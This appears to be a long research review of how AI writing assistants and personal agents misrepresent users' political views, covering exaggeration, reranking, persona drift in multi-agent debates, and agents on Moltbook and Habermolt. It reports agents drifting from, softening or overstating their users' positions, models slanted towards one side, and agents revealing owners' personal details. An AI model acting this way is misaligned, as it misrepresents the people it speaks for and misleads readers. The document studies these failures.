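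Reasons change in a similar way in professional writing. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, choosing papers that had one review by a person and one that a detection tool classed as AI-written. The AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability, while people commented more often on clarity and relevance. Reviewers who used a model to write their reviews may have had different priorities to begin with. Still, they had a good reason to check the text, because senior colleagues could see their names.

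### Why approval is a weak safeguard

One safeguard is to have the user read every post before it goes out. The British writers did this and approved nearly everything. They edited 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and the typical edited paragraph stayed about 96% the same. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Laziness can't explain this preference, since they had already written their own paragraph. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI's text, they said it reflected their opinion better.

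The same people objected to some of the models' changes. On a 0-to-100 scale of acceptability, they gave an average of 80.8 to changes that would make their writing clearer but only 35.0 to changes that would make their political views seem more extreme. Abdulhai and colleagues call a similar contradiction the "paradox of preferences". Heavy users in their trial said the essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone.

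Users may approve these posts partly because they check a text by asking whether they agree with it. Someone mildly in favour of a fuel tax can agree with every sentence of a strong argument for one. The post is misleading because it leaves out the person's doubts, and a missing sentence is harder to notice than a wrong one. A shift of a few points is also hard to see in a single text, even if it matters across thousands.

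Approval also proves little if the text has changed the user's mind. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which writing with AI changed both the opinions people expressed and those they held afterwards.

The writers in the study had little at stake, and people would probably read more carefully if their neighbours were going to see the result. But the writers also had advantages that an agent's user won't have. They had just worked out their own position in full and had only three paragraphs to check. A user who approves a dozen posts on her phone has done none of that thinking and may stop reading closely.

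### Warnings and instructions

Notices about AI's effects on writing, including warnings about the distortions, did not significantly change how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. In the second study, with 669 new writers, most saw a notice before editing the paragraph and again before choosing between the versions. Depending on the group, the notice said that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, that it tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, or all of these things. Writers who saw no notice edited the text 23.1% of the time and preferred it 57.8% of the time.

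With 154 to 185 writers in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. The notices also described only what AI tends to do in general. A notice telling a writer that readers will place her at 85 when she rated herself at 70 would give her something specific to correct, but the study did not include one.

The third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tried to change the text itself. One method added 113 words to the model's instructions to tell it that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. The reduction in exaggeration was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.08). The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) reports a similar result from an editing experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues, in which models changed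 the direction of posts even when told to preserve the meaning. Adding "don't exaggerate my views" to an agent's persona file is therefore unlikely to be enough.

### Choosing the least distorted draft

The other method, reranking, has the model write several drafts and picks one by its predicted effect on readers. To make those predictions, Röttger and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4.1 on ratings from the main study. The first predicts where readers will place the writer of a given paragraph, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The second uses only the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would have placed her if they had read her own paragraph.

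The writing model then produces ten candidate paragraphs. If sₖ is the predicted position for candidate k and t is the prediction from the bullet points, the difference in extremity is

δₖ = |sₖ − 50| − |t − 50|

A positive δ means the candidate sounds more extreme than the writer's own text would have, and a negative δ means it sounds milder. The system multiplies the size of δ by 0.688 if positive and by 0.448 if negative, then picks the candidate with the lowest result. The weights come from the main study, where 68.8% of writers objected to seeming more extreme and 44.8% to seeming more moderate.

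Here is an invented example in which the writer's own text would have put her at 70, so that |t − 50| is 20.

| Candidate | Predicted position | δ | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | +8 | 5.5 |
| B | 60 | −10 | 4.5 |
| C | 74 | +4 | 2.8 |
| D | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The system would choose B over A, even though B is further from the target, because the weights penalise a draft less for being too mild than for being too strong. C is better than both. D argues for the opposite side but has no penalty, because the formula compares only distances from the middle. A model working from one-sided bullet points will seldom write something like D, but models do occasionally reverse a stance, so an agent that posts without review would need a separate check that the draft argues for the user's side.

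Reranking reduced the average exaggeration by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. It could still serve individual users badly. The prediction from bullet points was off by 9.28 points on average, more than the exaggeration it was supposed to correct.

With reranking, writers preferred the AI's text to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% without any intervention. Reranking also reduced changes that writers welcomed, including about 27% of the gains in both confidence and clarity and 17% of the gain in apparent knowledge. Readers tended to find more extreme texts more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52), so choosing a less extreme draft usually meant choosing a less confident and less clear one.

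The researchers conclude that developers will have little incentive to build less distorting assistants unless someone finds a way around this trade-off. Personal agents might be a slightly easier case, because a user who doesn't read each post can't prefer the exaggerated draft and may not miss it. But she will also never notice that her agent needs correcting.

### Trust and persuasion

The last two studies, in June 2026, tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. Both paired paragraphs that a model had written from bullet points in the main study with the same writers' own paragraphs. The researchers selected the 200 pairs in which the two versions' ratings differed most and the 200 in which they differed least. They left out pairs whose writers preferred their own text.

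In the trust study, 802 readers saw four paragraphs each. For every paragraph, they had 20 pence and could send any part of it to the author. The researchers told them that the author would receive three times the amount sent and could return any part of it, so sending more indicated more trust. In fact, the researchers fixed the returns at one and a half times what each reader had sent. Readers sent 1.56 pence more to AI-assisted writers than to unaided ones. The difference was 2.49 pence for the pairs with the most distortion and 0.58 pence for those with the least.

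The persuasion study asked 7,996 readers for their views on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the text's position than human-written ones did. The advantage was 2.87 points with high distortion and not significant with low distortion.

Röttger and colleagues infer that these effects come specifically from AI text that distorts readers' impressions. The pairs don't quite establish that, because nobody assigned the level of distortion at random. A model changes readers' impressions most when the original is short, vague or badly written, and those originals are also the easiest to improve on. The distortion score counts increases in clarity and informativeness as well as extremity, so better writing could account for much of the extra trust and persuasion. Either way, readers in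 the trust study sent more money to the same people because a model had written for them.

### Distortion or better writing?

A defender of these tools could say the same about all of the results. Most people aren't trained writers. If a clumsy paragraph hides how strongly someone feels, a clearer one will correctly make them seem more extreme. The writers' explanations support this, since many said the AI's version reflected their opinion better.

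The main measure only compares the two texts with each other, so researchers can't use it to answer this objection. Suppose a user rates her support for a wealth tax at 80. Readers of her own paragraph put her at 70, and readers of the AI's version put her at 76. The measured distortion is +6, but readers' error has fallen from 10 points to 4. If she had rated herself at 68, the same change would have raised the error from 2 points to 8. To tell improvement from distortion, researchers also need the user's own rating, preferably from before she sees any AI text.

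Röttger and colleagues compared readers' ratings, for example of the writer's confidence, with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made readers less accurate. This is the best evidence that the changes are mostly distortion. But the main article doesn't report the result separately for each quality that readers rated, so greater clarity could still have helped them judge some of these qualities. Writers and readers may also use the scales differently. A writer who says she is 74% confident may not mean what a reader means by 74%.

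Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed over 880,000 texts and found that models kept the core content when they polished writing, but reduced variation in its complexity by 21–50%. They also studied writing by people who had filled in questionnaires about themselves. According to SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), the researchers identified those people's traits less accurately after a model had edited the texts. A post can therefore keep its main point but reflect its user's traits less accurately.

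If the models had only been completing what the student writers were trying to do, the students' own revisions, made with time and expert advice, should have changed the essays in the same direction as the models' revisions. Instead, the students' changes were smaller and went in many directions. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that an assistant should aim for the text a person would have produced with enough time and effort, which is close to the "would say" standard. But some people may never manage to write what they mean, however long they try, and for them a model's version could still be more faithful.

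A useful test would compare a model with a skilled human editor. The editor could interview the user and revise her draft, the model could revise it using the same material, and strangers could judge from each version where she stands. Clearer texts tend to seem more extreme, so the editor's version might also shift readers' judgments. If both versions brought those judgments closer to the position the user had recorded beforehand, the shift would be an improvement. If only the editor's did, the model would be adding something of its own.

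## How positions shift when an agent argues back

Suppose an agent with a standing instruction to argue its user's side posts about rent control, and a landlord replies with figures on falling construction. The model writes its answer from its *context*, which is all the text it receives at that moment: the instructions, the user's profile, its own earlier posts and the landlord's reply. If the instructions and profile total 500 words and each message in the thread is 100 words, the instructions and profile make up 83% of the context after one message and 20% after twenty.

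The agent's position could move for several reasons as the thread grows. The landlord's arguments may change what the model writes, or the profile may lose influence as it becomes a smaller part of the text. The model may also give way because training has taught it to agree with people, or return to its default leaning. Researchers have tested the effect of opponents by hiding their messages, the effect of the default leaning by retraining models, and the habit of agreeing by putting two opponents in one conversation. The evidence that the profile loses influence this way is only indirect and comes from experiments with reminders. Almost all of these tests used simulated people.

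### Simulated Republicans and Democrats

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) staged debates using GPT-3.5 and two small open models. Each model invented backstories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, who then argued about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated how serious the problem was, from 0 to 10. A third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American", showed the model's default position.

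Across 40 debates per topic, the partisan agents moved towards the third, default agent, mostly in the first round. On every topic except immigration, the default agent's position was closer to the Democrat's, so the Republican moved further. The partisans moved the same way when the default agent was absent. Even two Republican agents talking to each other became more moderate, whereas like-minded people often become more extreme.

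To test the cause, the researchers retrained Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers written by an agent with a partisan backstory. Agents with unchanged backstories then moved in a Republican direction if the training answers were Republican, and in a Democratic direction if they were Democratic. This is good evidence that the model's own leaning causes some of the drift. But these models are now very old, and how serious someone rates a problem is weak evidence of what they want done about it.

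*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) used more specific questions and five models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o mini. A neutral agent, a Republican and a Democrat gave opening statements, argued for ten rounds and gave closing statements. The researchers ran each debate ten times and had another model, Mistral 7B, score every message from 1 to 7. The Republican usually moved towards the neutral agent, while the other two stayed near their starting points.

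They also measured whether agents returned to their opening position at the end:

R = (middle average − final score) / (middle average − opening score)

If an agent opens at 2, averages 3 in the middle rounds and closes at 2.5, R is (3 − 2.5) / (3 − 2) = 0.5, so it has gone halfway back. A negative R means that the closing statement moved even further from the opening one. The Republican agent's average R was −2.18 when the researchers announced the last round and −0.03 when they did not. The exact values are not very reliable, because R becomes huge whenever the middle rounds barely differ from the opening. On some topics, agents from the same party made each other more extreme, so a return to the default isn't inevitable.

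### How much do opponents matter?

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that changes sides during a debate has been persuaded, as it appears. They used six models, most of them current, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. Six simulated Koreans, three on each side of a policy question, each spoke once per round for three rounds. They chose a side privately before the debate and after each round. Between 35% and 50% of participants changed sides.

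The researchers then repeated the exercise with each agent seeing only its own earlier turns. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same split as before. Asking the question again without any discussion changed 16% of answers. Most of the movement therefore occurred without arguments from other agents. Those arguments had a small effect, mostly confined to the one question that had divided the simulated people from the start.

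A group's starting position also made little difference to its final one. Groups that began united for a position, united against it or evenly split ended up with similar positions on six of seven questions.

When the researchers used the simplest remedy, restating an agent's starting position in one line, far fewer agents changed sides. This held for all six models. Having the agent argue for its position in an opening turn worked about as well. Agents shifted again when the researchers removed the agent's own messages from the text it saw before choosing a side, so the effect depended on those messages. These results are encouraging for personal agents, because their first post usually stays in the thread. But if that post overstated the user's view, the agent may stick to the overstatement.

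Some experiments found much less movement. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that agents kept their chosen option in 92–97% of cases, and that ordering one agent to disagree rarely changed the other's position. Those agents were defending their own answers, so they may have started close to the model's default and had little reason to move. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), most models kept to their assigned sides for five turns. When the researchers added a relationship between the two agents, some models switched sides in nearly every run. An agent might therefore argue differently with its user's employer than with a stranger.

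### Whose arguments a model accepts

In debates, models' positions shift more than people's do. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated chatbots that took the opposite side. The people's positions moved 0.12 points more on a rating scale than those of a group that only read statements, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The chatbots' positions moved 1.20 points towards the person they were debating.

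In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) found that a speaker's politics affect how receptive models are to their arguments, which suggests that the models aren't just agreeing with whoever is speaking. Four open models from the Qwen and Llama families answered a political question and then received up to five messages from someone trying to change their position. The messages came from 5,376 real debates on Debate.org and nearly 150,000 simulated conversations. Other models judged whether each reply challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the debater's argument, and the researchers counted the last two as adopting it.

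In simulations where debaters chose their own side, adoption of left-wing debaters' arguments rose from 48% after the first message to 82% after the fifth. Adoption of radical right debaters' arguments rose from 9% to 19%. After statistical adjustment, the gap between left and right was 36.5 percentage points in these simulations and 7.6 points with real arguments.

Much of the larger gap arose because left-wing debaters often defended positions the models already favoured. The researchers therefore had debaters of every political type argue both sides of each question, using reasons typical of their own politics. The gap was still 13.6 points.

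The models' leftward lean also persisted when two opponents argued in the same conversation. In the reconstructed Debate.org exchanges, the models preferred the left-wing participant in 61% of eligible comparisons and the right-wing participant in 33%, a gap that a habit of agreeing with the current speaker can't explain.

Training can change the pattern. The researchers trained copies of the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The gap was 13.1 points in favour of the left after training on Wikipedia and 1.2 points in favour of the right after training on Grokipedia.

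The models in this study had no user to represent, and a detailed user profile might make them concede less. If the pattern does carry over to personal agents, a conservative's agent would concede more to a socialist than a socialist's agent would to a conservative, and over many threads this would pull the agents' positions to the left. However, an agent can accept an argument without changing sides, such as by granting that rent caps discourage building while still supporting them.

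### When the facts are against the user

An opponent may also post evidence that the user is wrong. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, studied a related case in a system that assesses political statements from several viewpoints. One model receives a fact-check report in its prompt and acts as a "charitable" advocate, looking for the legitimate point behind a statement. Across five attempts at each of 30 English statements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to this role in 39% of its texts and Mistral Large in 67%. When Claude failed, it often attacked the statement, while Mistral more often gave a balanced assessment.

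Claude kept the role every time it rated the statement's facts as plausible or verified, about half the time when it rated the statement as opinion or unverifiable, and never when it rated the facts as distorted. Some of these failures to keep the role are weak evidence of a firm limit, because the prompt told the model to put the fact-check above its role. The advocate also rated the facts itself, and a text that attacks a statement will naturally come with a low rating. Mistral Large classified all the texts, including its own, which makes the comparison between the two models less reliable.

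Each text was a single assessment with no opponent to answer, so the experiment doesn't measure drift over a conversation. But it suggests that an agent could turn against its user's position when a reply includes a fact-check.

### Would the user have changed her mind too?

Some changes in an agent's position are welcome. If the landlord shows that the user's figure for rents was wrong, the user would probably want her agent to stop using it, and she might soften her view as well. She would object if the agent abandoned her position because the thread had become long or because its model is biased towards the other side. Under the "would say" standard, a change is faithful if she would have made it after reading the same replies.

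Most of these experiments can't show whether an agent's user would have been persuaded too, because the users are invented and can't be asked. A few can identify changes that good arguments didn't cause. When Jang and colleagues hid the other agents' messages, arguments in those messages couldn't have caused any change of side. The retraining experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues also helps, because a user's willingness to be persuaded shouldn't depend on which version of a model her agent uses.

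*DEBATE* (2025) collected discussions among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups on 107 topics, along with their private opinions, and had agents play the same people. The agents converged much more strongly than the people had. Training small models on the human discussions reduced the extra convergence, but the models' opinions still changed differently from people's. So agents make some concessions that people wouldn't, although a comparison between groups can't show which ones.

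Jang and colleagues attempted something similar with a 2017 public consultation on two South Korean nuclear reactors. They built agents from 498 respondents' records, but the agents failed to reproduce how the panel's opinions changed. None of these studies showed real users a concession their agent had made and asked whether they accepted it.

### Slipping out of character

Longer conversations provide more direct evidence that models return to their defaults. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds each. The models gradually lost the characters' knowledge, style and personality, and their answers became more like those of the same model with no character. This happened faster when people asked for practical help than when they asked the character about itself. The instructions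 were still in context, because the conversations fit well within the models' context windows.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models while the models played 275 roles and while they answered as the usual assistant. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. The researchers subtracted the average for the roles from the average for normal answers to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A response's position along it shows how close the model is to its normal character.

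For Gemma 2 27B, the traits closest to the default included "calm" and "moderate", and the roles furthest from it included "zealot". A model may therefore have difficulty staying in character as an angry partisan.

The researchers then followed conversations of up to 15 turns in which the models had no assigned role. Helping with code and writing kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away. The other party's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where a response fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. If this also applies to political agents, a request for sources in the middle of a heated thread might bring back the neutral assistant. The study didn't test that, and it only measured movement away from the default.

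The opponent's model may matter too. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages tended to end up in a characteristic region, or "attractor", on a map that places texts with similar content and style close together. The researchers then paired different models and measured how much closer together they ended:

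contraction = 1 − (distance when debating each other / distance when each debates itself)

On average, two models ended 23.6% closer together after debating each other than after debating themselves, so a gap of 10 units would shrink to about 7.6. The change ranged from a 68% reduction for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to a slight increase for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Models often influenced each other unequally. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards its partners' usual end points, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%.

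Agents that move closer together on this map don't necessarily agree. When the models rated their own stances, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften their positions, whichever side they were on, and some GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal ended up more supportive of it. Grok kept a strong stance throughout.

But self-ratings may miss some drift. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing people with ADHD kept describing themselves consistently while outside ratings of their behaviour showed the symptoms fading. An agent could likewise keep saying that it opposes rent control while its replies become steadily milder.

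### Reminding the agent who it speaks for

If the profile loses influence as the conversation grows, repeating it should help. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested such reminders in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and the same four models rated the symptoms visible in the text from 0 to 54. Some reminders came on a fixed schedule, and others only when the score had moved too far from its starting level.

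| Reminder | When it came | Average score at first check | Average score at last check | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two general sentences | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two general sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description of the student | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description of the student | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
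| Instruction about the behaviour that had drifted | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending reminders only after drift appeared worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. The content of the reminders mattered much more than their timing. In the most successful version, a separate model compared recent messages with the student's earlier behaviour and wrote a short correction for the next reply. A political equivalent might be "You have stopped objecting to rent caps on new buildings. The user still opposes them."

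The results are consistent with the models relying less on the profile over time, but the researchers didn't measure that reliance. ADHD symptoms are also quite different from political views. The corrections aimed to restore the agent's behaviour at the first check rather than match a real person's, so a political agent that had exaggerated its user's view in its first few replies would receive reminders to keep exaggerating.

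### Reading and repetitive work

An agent also accumulates text between replies. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models 51 political questions before and after they read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The models' stated views tended to move towards the politics of the text. The changes were smaller, between 1.7% and 10.8%, when the models did their own web research, perhaps because they read mostly short excerpts.

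In a smaller test with Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, the researchers hid the sentences most relevant to each question, but this didn't consistently reduce the shift. So the general slant of the reading seems to matter as well as its arguments. A shift caused by slant is hard to defend as persuasion, since a user wouldn't expect her agent's view on abortion to change because it had read a long book about something else.

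Debate had a larger effect in the same study. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its answers, but the questions were about moral dilemmas and safety, not politics. Neither test gave the models a user's views to maintain.

Even work with no political content may affect the political views a model expresses. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a Substack post by aleximas, describes 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarised a technical document. Half the agents had their work accepted quickly. The others had to revise adequate work five or six times without being told why. In a survey afterwards, the agents that had to keep revising expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system.

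The difference was only 2–5% of the seven-point scale, though for Claude it was about 0.6 standard deviations. Claude also became more supportive of redistribution and labour unions, while the other two models did not. Unequal pay and a rude manager had little effect. The models may have been playing the familiar part of a mistreated worker, and some of their writing showed they recognised the situation as a test.

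In a smaller follow-up, more relevant to agents with long-term memory, agents wrote notes for future versions of themselves, and new agents read the notes before doing the easy version of the job. Notes from the repetitive sessions also shifted the new agents' attitudes, even though those notes rarely mentioned politics. A user who searched her agent's memory for political opinions could miss the entries that were affecting its posts.

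## What agents acting for real people have done

Most of the evidence so far comes from invented users or from people working with a writing assistant. Three projects from 2026 come closer to agents acting for real people. Researchers compared agents' posts on Moltbook with their owners' posts on X. On Habermolt, agents interview their users and then submit opinions for them. In a Google DeepMind project, agents argued over how to divide a budget, first for simulated people and then for 746 real ones.

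### Moltbook agents and their owners

Moltbook publicly links each agent to the X account of the person who set it up, so Luo and colleagues could compare agents' posts with their owners' tweets. They collected the posts on February 2, 2026, in the platform's first week. The site listed about 1.6 million agents, but only 20,894 had ever posted. Dropping agents whose owners had no usable tweets left 10,659 pairs. The typical agent had written two posts, and the researchers collected at most ten recent tweets from each owner.

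The researchers scored owners and agents on 43 features, from favourite topics to the use of capital letters. For politics, Gemini 2.5 Flash read everything an account had written and scored the account from −1 (strongly liberal) to +1 (strongly conservative). The researchers calculated a rank correlation, which measures whether more conservative owners tend to have more conservative agents. A value of 1 means that owners and agents fall in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

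Owners and agents matched better than chance on 37 of the 43 features, but always weakly. The highest correlation was 0.174, for capital letters. For politics it was 0.061, so knowing an owner's politics barely helps to predict the agent's. The figure changes with the choice of pairs:

| Pairs included | Number of pairs | Correlation in political ideology |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,659 | 0.061 |
| Owners with ten tweets | 2,258 | 0.080 |
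| Agents with no public description | 5,278 | 0.037 |
| Owner and agent both clearly political | 29 | 0.676 |

The last row suggests that agents follow their owners quite closely when they write about politics. But with only 29 pairs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The selection also leaves out every owner with strong views whose agent wrote nothing political. Owners who want an agent to post about politics probably also tell it more about their own politics. Luo and colleagues treat the number as a description of those 29 pairs only.

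Another measure, which counted partisan phrases, gave a correlation of 0.087 across 295 pairs, too few to rule out chance. The list of right-wing phrases includes "freedom", "based" and "triggered", which programmers and their agents routinely use without any political meaning.

### What the correlation can't show

A rank correlation depends only on order. If no two accounts tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

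where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between an owner's rank and the agent's rank. Suppose three owners are at −40, +10 and +60 on the scale from −100 to +100, and their agents post at −70, −20 and +30. Every agent is 30 points to the left of its owner, but the order is the same, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1. Agents at −20, +5 and +30 would also give a ρ of 1, although they are only half as partisan as their owners. Even a perfect correlation would therefore leave room for a strong pull or a lot of moderation.

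A common shift should show up in the averages instead, and these were almost equal, at +0.007 for owners and +0.001 for agents. But Gemini's instructions were to give a score near zero both to centrists and to accounts that don't discuss politics, so a convinced moderate and someone who tweets only about Bitcoin get similar scores. If only 5% of the pairs contained any politics, a leftward shift of 0.12 in those pairs would change the overall average by 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006, which is the entire difference between owners and agents.

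The same problem affects the spread of the scores. The standard deviation was 0.143 for owners and 0.068 for agents, so the agents' scores varied about half as much. This could mean that agents make their owners' politics milder, but it could also mean that fewer agents post about politics. For example, if every political account scored either +0.5 or −0.5, in equal numbers, and every other account scored 0, these standard deviations would mean that about 8% of owners and 2% of agents were political. The political agents would be as partisan as the political owners.

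Political posts are rare on Moltbook. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify 673,127 posts from the platform's first weeks. It labelled 2.5% of them political, which included anything about government, elections, law or war, and 1% political propaganda. Only 1,402 of 93,714 agents posted any of the propaganda, and ten agents wrote 24% of it, so the findings of a study of political posts on Moltbook could easily reflect mainly a few very active accounts.

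A more basic difficulty is that Moltbook agents often speak as themselves, and some refer to their owner as "my human". An agent that posts about machine rights while its owner tweets about taxes hasn't necessarily misrepresented anyone. The researchers couldn't tell which agents were instructed to speak for their owners, because the owners' configuration files are private.

### A more cheerful tone

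Agents sounded more positive than their owners, averaging 0.447 on a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.129 for the owners. They used about a third as many angry words (0.5 per 1,000 instead of 1.4) and over three times as many joyful ones. Writing assistants changed the tone of British writers' opinions in the same direction.

The sentiment gap is probably smaller than it looks. The scoring tool, VADER, adds up the ratings of all the emotional words in a text before converting the total to the scale, so longer texts tend to get more extreme scores. The typical agent post was more than four times as long as the typical tweet. The proportion of positive wording rose only from 9.0% to 11.2%, and the proportion of negative wording hardly changed. Text length doesn't distort the anger figures in this way, because they are rates per 1,000 words. But people may be angrier on X than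 they would be on a new hobby forum, and nobody has compared the agents' posts with forum posts by the same owners.

Owners who wrote more negatively than others tended to have agents that did too. The correlation was 0.153, well above the one for politics. An agent may pick up its user's mood more readily than their political opinions, perhaps because every message conveys some mood but few mention politics.

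### Accounts that people ran themselves

Some Moltbook "agents" may have been people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security research which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and an investigation which found that people could post directly as any agent. Posts that owners wrote themselves would match the owners' politics, making agents look more faithful than they are.

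Li tried to identify them by timing. The software wakes an agent at regular intervals, while people post when they feel like it. The measure is the *coefficient of variation* of the gaps between posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.3. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (CoV below 0.5) and 54.8% as influenced by humans (above 1.0). After a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours and reset every login, the irregular accounts came back first, which supports the method. The method will still misclassify some agents, such as one that runs every four hours but posts only when a discussion fits its instructions, because its gaps will also be irregular.

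When Luo and colleagues removed 942 agents that met at least three of four criteria, such as rarely posting overnight, the political correlation fell only slightly, from 0.061 to 0.059. When they instead used Li's threshold, which removed 2,142 agents, the correlation fell by about 40%, to 0.037, but remained statistically significant. Politics was among the features that changed most.

They describe the overall effect of these exclusions as negligible, which is fair for most of the 43 features but less so for politics. The timing test needs at least three posts, and only 4,197 agents had that many. The researchers flagged about half of those, close to Li's estimate, and kept the 6,462 agents they couldn't test in the sample. If many of the untested agents were also human-run, the true correlation for autonomous agents could be lower than 0.037. But the test may have removed real agents whose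 owners had asked them to write particular posts, which is an ordinary way to use a personal agent.

The study also found that agents that resembled their owners more closely were somewhat more likely to reveal personal details about them, such as their job, city or health. Another model, Claude Haiku, checked the posts and found at least one such detail in the posts of 34.6% of agents. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the flagged posts by hand, about 12% were false alarms. A user who gives her agent a fuller profile to keep it faithful to her therefore also gives it more personal details that it could reveal.

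Moltbook has grown much larger since that first week. The October version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. If researchers could match that many agents to owners, and clearly political pairs were as common as before, they would have about 500 such pairs instead of 29.

### Opinions submitted on Habermolt

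Habermolt avoids one of Moltbook's problems because each opinion on Habermolt is supposed to be the user's own. By May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 debates, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Habermolt's own agents write from memory or after an interview on the topic, and some users connect an agent that runs on their own software, such as OpenClaw.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, using the cosine similarity of the texts' embeddings. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when the texts have less in common.

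| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomously, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| Agent hosted outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions in one debate began with "Technical safety governance is". Almost all of those agents had what the researchers call a "substantial" memory of their user, but the threshold for "substantial" was only 200 characters, or two to three sentences.

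The outside agents presumably ran on a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as similar. Low and colleagues therefore suspect that language models in general answer such questions alike, and that an agent defaults to its model's tendencies where it lacks information about its user. That would be a form of homogenisation.

The comparison with interviews is weaker than the table suggests. Users chose whether to be interviewed, and those who did may have had more unusual opinions or picked debates with more room for disagreement. Only 33 opinions involved an interview. Above all, nobody collected the opinions that users would have written themselves. If most users did agree about AI governance, a similarity of 0.745 might be accurate and 0.649 might partly reflect stray details from the interviews. Shared views are a less likely explanation for the identical openings, because 36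 people would hardly have started with the same four words.

Across 772 autonomous opinions, agents with longer profiles wrote opinions slightly more like everyone else's. The correlation of +0.15 is weak, and people who write a lot about themselves on a platform about AI and democracy may be more alike than the rest. Still, the result is consistent with the finding that the digital twins gained little from over 500 answers on other subjects.

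### How Habermolt combines opinions

After submitting an opinion, each agent ranks a set of proposed group statements and can add one of its own. The platform picks the winner with the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time and uses chains of victories to settle circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When somebody adds a statement later, the platform places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent next wakes up. Until then, a user's ranking can include a statement that neither she nor her agent has read.

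Low and colleagues tested this system against nine others on ten debates. For each agent, a model judge read the user's profile and opinion and chose whether the statement from the method under test represented the user better than one from a single model call that summarised everyone's opinions. Another judge rated each statement from 1 to 5 on how specific and practical it was. The platform's method did best on representation, while a single model call told to be specific produced the most practical statements.

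| Method | Preferred to the plain summary (GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge) | Practicality (same judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's rankings | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Single call, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

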